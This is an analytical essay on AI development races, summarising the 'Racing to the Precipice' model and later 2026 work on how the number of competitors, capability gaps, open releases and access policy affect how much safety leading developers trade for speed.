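*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides a well-known formal basis for the claim that more competitors mean more danger. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

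A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in skill decide the race, and cutting corners gains little.

Suppose n teams are racing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. Let s be the safety level they all choose, measured as the chance of avoiding disaster, e how much a team prefers winning to losing, and μ the range over which capability varies. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also creates an expected loss of ε/n, because it raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team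 would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so each additional team makes all of them less careful.

If each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team wins, but the weaker it is, the less careful it is, because a rival may be close behind. If every team's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. The runner-up can win only by being less careful than the leader by more than Δ, which is not worth the risk as long as the leader's safety level is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e.

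Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger in most of these cases. The exception is a race that depends mainly on skill and in which each team knows only its own capability. The winner then takes risks only if it is weak, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak. Knowing more about rivals also tends to raise the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising.

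### A competitor that cannot win

All of these results assume that every team draws its capability from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely as anyone to come first. That assumption fits poorly when a government with 10,000 chips competes with OpenAI. Armstrong and colleagues defended the case of complete ignorance in 2013 by arguing that nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers in 2026 know roughly how much computing power they and their rivals have, and they can compare benchmark scores.

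In a race model where teams know each other's capabilities, a distant follower doesn't affect the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader's capability is 9 and the runner-up's is 8.8. At maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If a third team joins with a capability of 3, the gap at the top is still 0.2 and the risk stays the same. If it joins with 8.9, the gap halves and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. A newcomer raises the risk only if it gets close to the leader, and no state programme has.

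DeepSeek is more worrying than the states that admired it, because an open release that narrows the gap between American and Chinese companies can make the leaders less careful even if it draws no new state into the race. This is close to what the AI Office feared. R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models, and Meta set up war rooms in response.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, who can each race or pause. If both pause, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. A player that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ and s = 0.85 is the safety level of a racing player.

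With σ at 0.25, racing alone multiplies a competitor's odds of winning by about 1.8. If two rivals are equal, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. If the rival has a lead of 1, it raises the laggard's chance only from 1.8% to 3.2%. A distant follower therefore gains very little by cutting corners, and the frontrunner has little reason to respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reviews older economic models of research races, in which competitors who fall far behind similarly become discouraged.

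Followers in the AI race may be more dangerous than Armstrong and colleagues' model implies, because it counts only the risk from the winner's AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, research adds to a danger that all the firms share. If a government's weaker model can still cause a catastrophe, for instance because someone steals it or its safeguards fail, every additional developer adds risk regardless of its rank.

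Leaders also act on their beliefs about rivals, even when a rival is only a possibility. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. At the Paris summit, US vice-president JD Vance said that "hand-wringing" over safety would not win the race. But American officials usually have China in mind as the rival, and the paper also assumes a race between the United States and China. An Emirati or Korean programme would add little to the competitive pressure unless it came much closer to the frontier.

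Finally, an agreement to slow down would be harder to reach with more frontier developers, because more governments would have to sign it and allow inspections. Formal work has hardly examined this problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two equal players and lists the absence of companies and smaller states as a limitation. A joint project of the kind that Leicht estimates would cost $500 billion would be the hardest to bring into an agreement, since its members could plausibly become the runner-up in the race.

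### How followers can lower the stakes

Capable followers may also make a race safer, because they make losing less harmful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this lowers "enmity", which measures how much worse a team considers losing than winning. When no team knows any team's capability, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Open releases could therefore add competitors without making the race more dangerous, as long as a losing country can soon download a model nearly as good as the winner's. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity.

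Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. In one possible future it describes, a few leading labs pull far ahead, and the United States gains great leverage over everyone who depends on them. In the other, open and fast-following models remain good enough for most purposes, which could lower the stakes of frontier competition for many countries. The memo treats which future will occur as the central uncertainty in national AI strategies. It therefore supports the optimistic view only if open and fast-following models remain good enough, which nobody can yet confirm.

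Späth argues more confidently that there are two separate contests. The United States and China compete for the frontier, where coming second is a serious and growing loss. Other states compete over the terms on which they depend on others, and can get AI that is good enough for logistics, drones or public services without training a frontier model. He attributes this to a "rubber-band" pattern, in which leading labs spend heavily to widen their lead and open models catch up within three to six months, largely through distillation. He thinks most states misread the contest and aim for a frontier they cannot reach, though the CNAS record suggests that many already understand which contest they are in.

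Späth's argument has an unresolved tension. If open models always catch up within months, a Chinese or American lead is also temporary, and coming second should not matter much to either country. He could answer that a lead of a few months compounds, for example if AI speeds up the research that produces the next model. But then open models would also fall further behind, and the countries that relied on them would be worse off every year. Späth accepts part of this. He calls the rubber band an observation about the recent past, and says that if distillation stopped working, states that had built their plans around open models would be stranded.

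Access policy affects the stakes of the race as much as technology does, because a government that expects its supplier to cut it off has more to lose from coming second. FSI reports that the main reaction abroad to the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic was alarm at an American "kill switch", with much less attention to the dangerous abilities that had prompted the restrictions.

The same memo finds that debates about AI sovereignty rarely address catastrophic risks, which many governments consider remote compared with jobs, dependence and market power. It suggests that the United States could offer assured access to its best models in return for safety commitments. Many governments do not currently trust such American promises, and they would also need to be convinced that the risks deserve attention.
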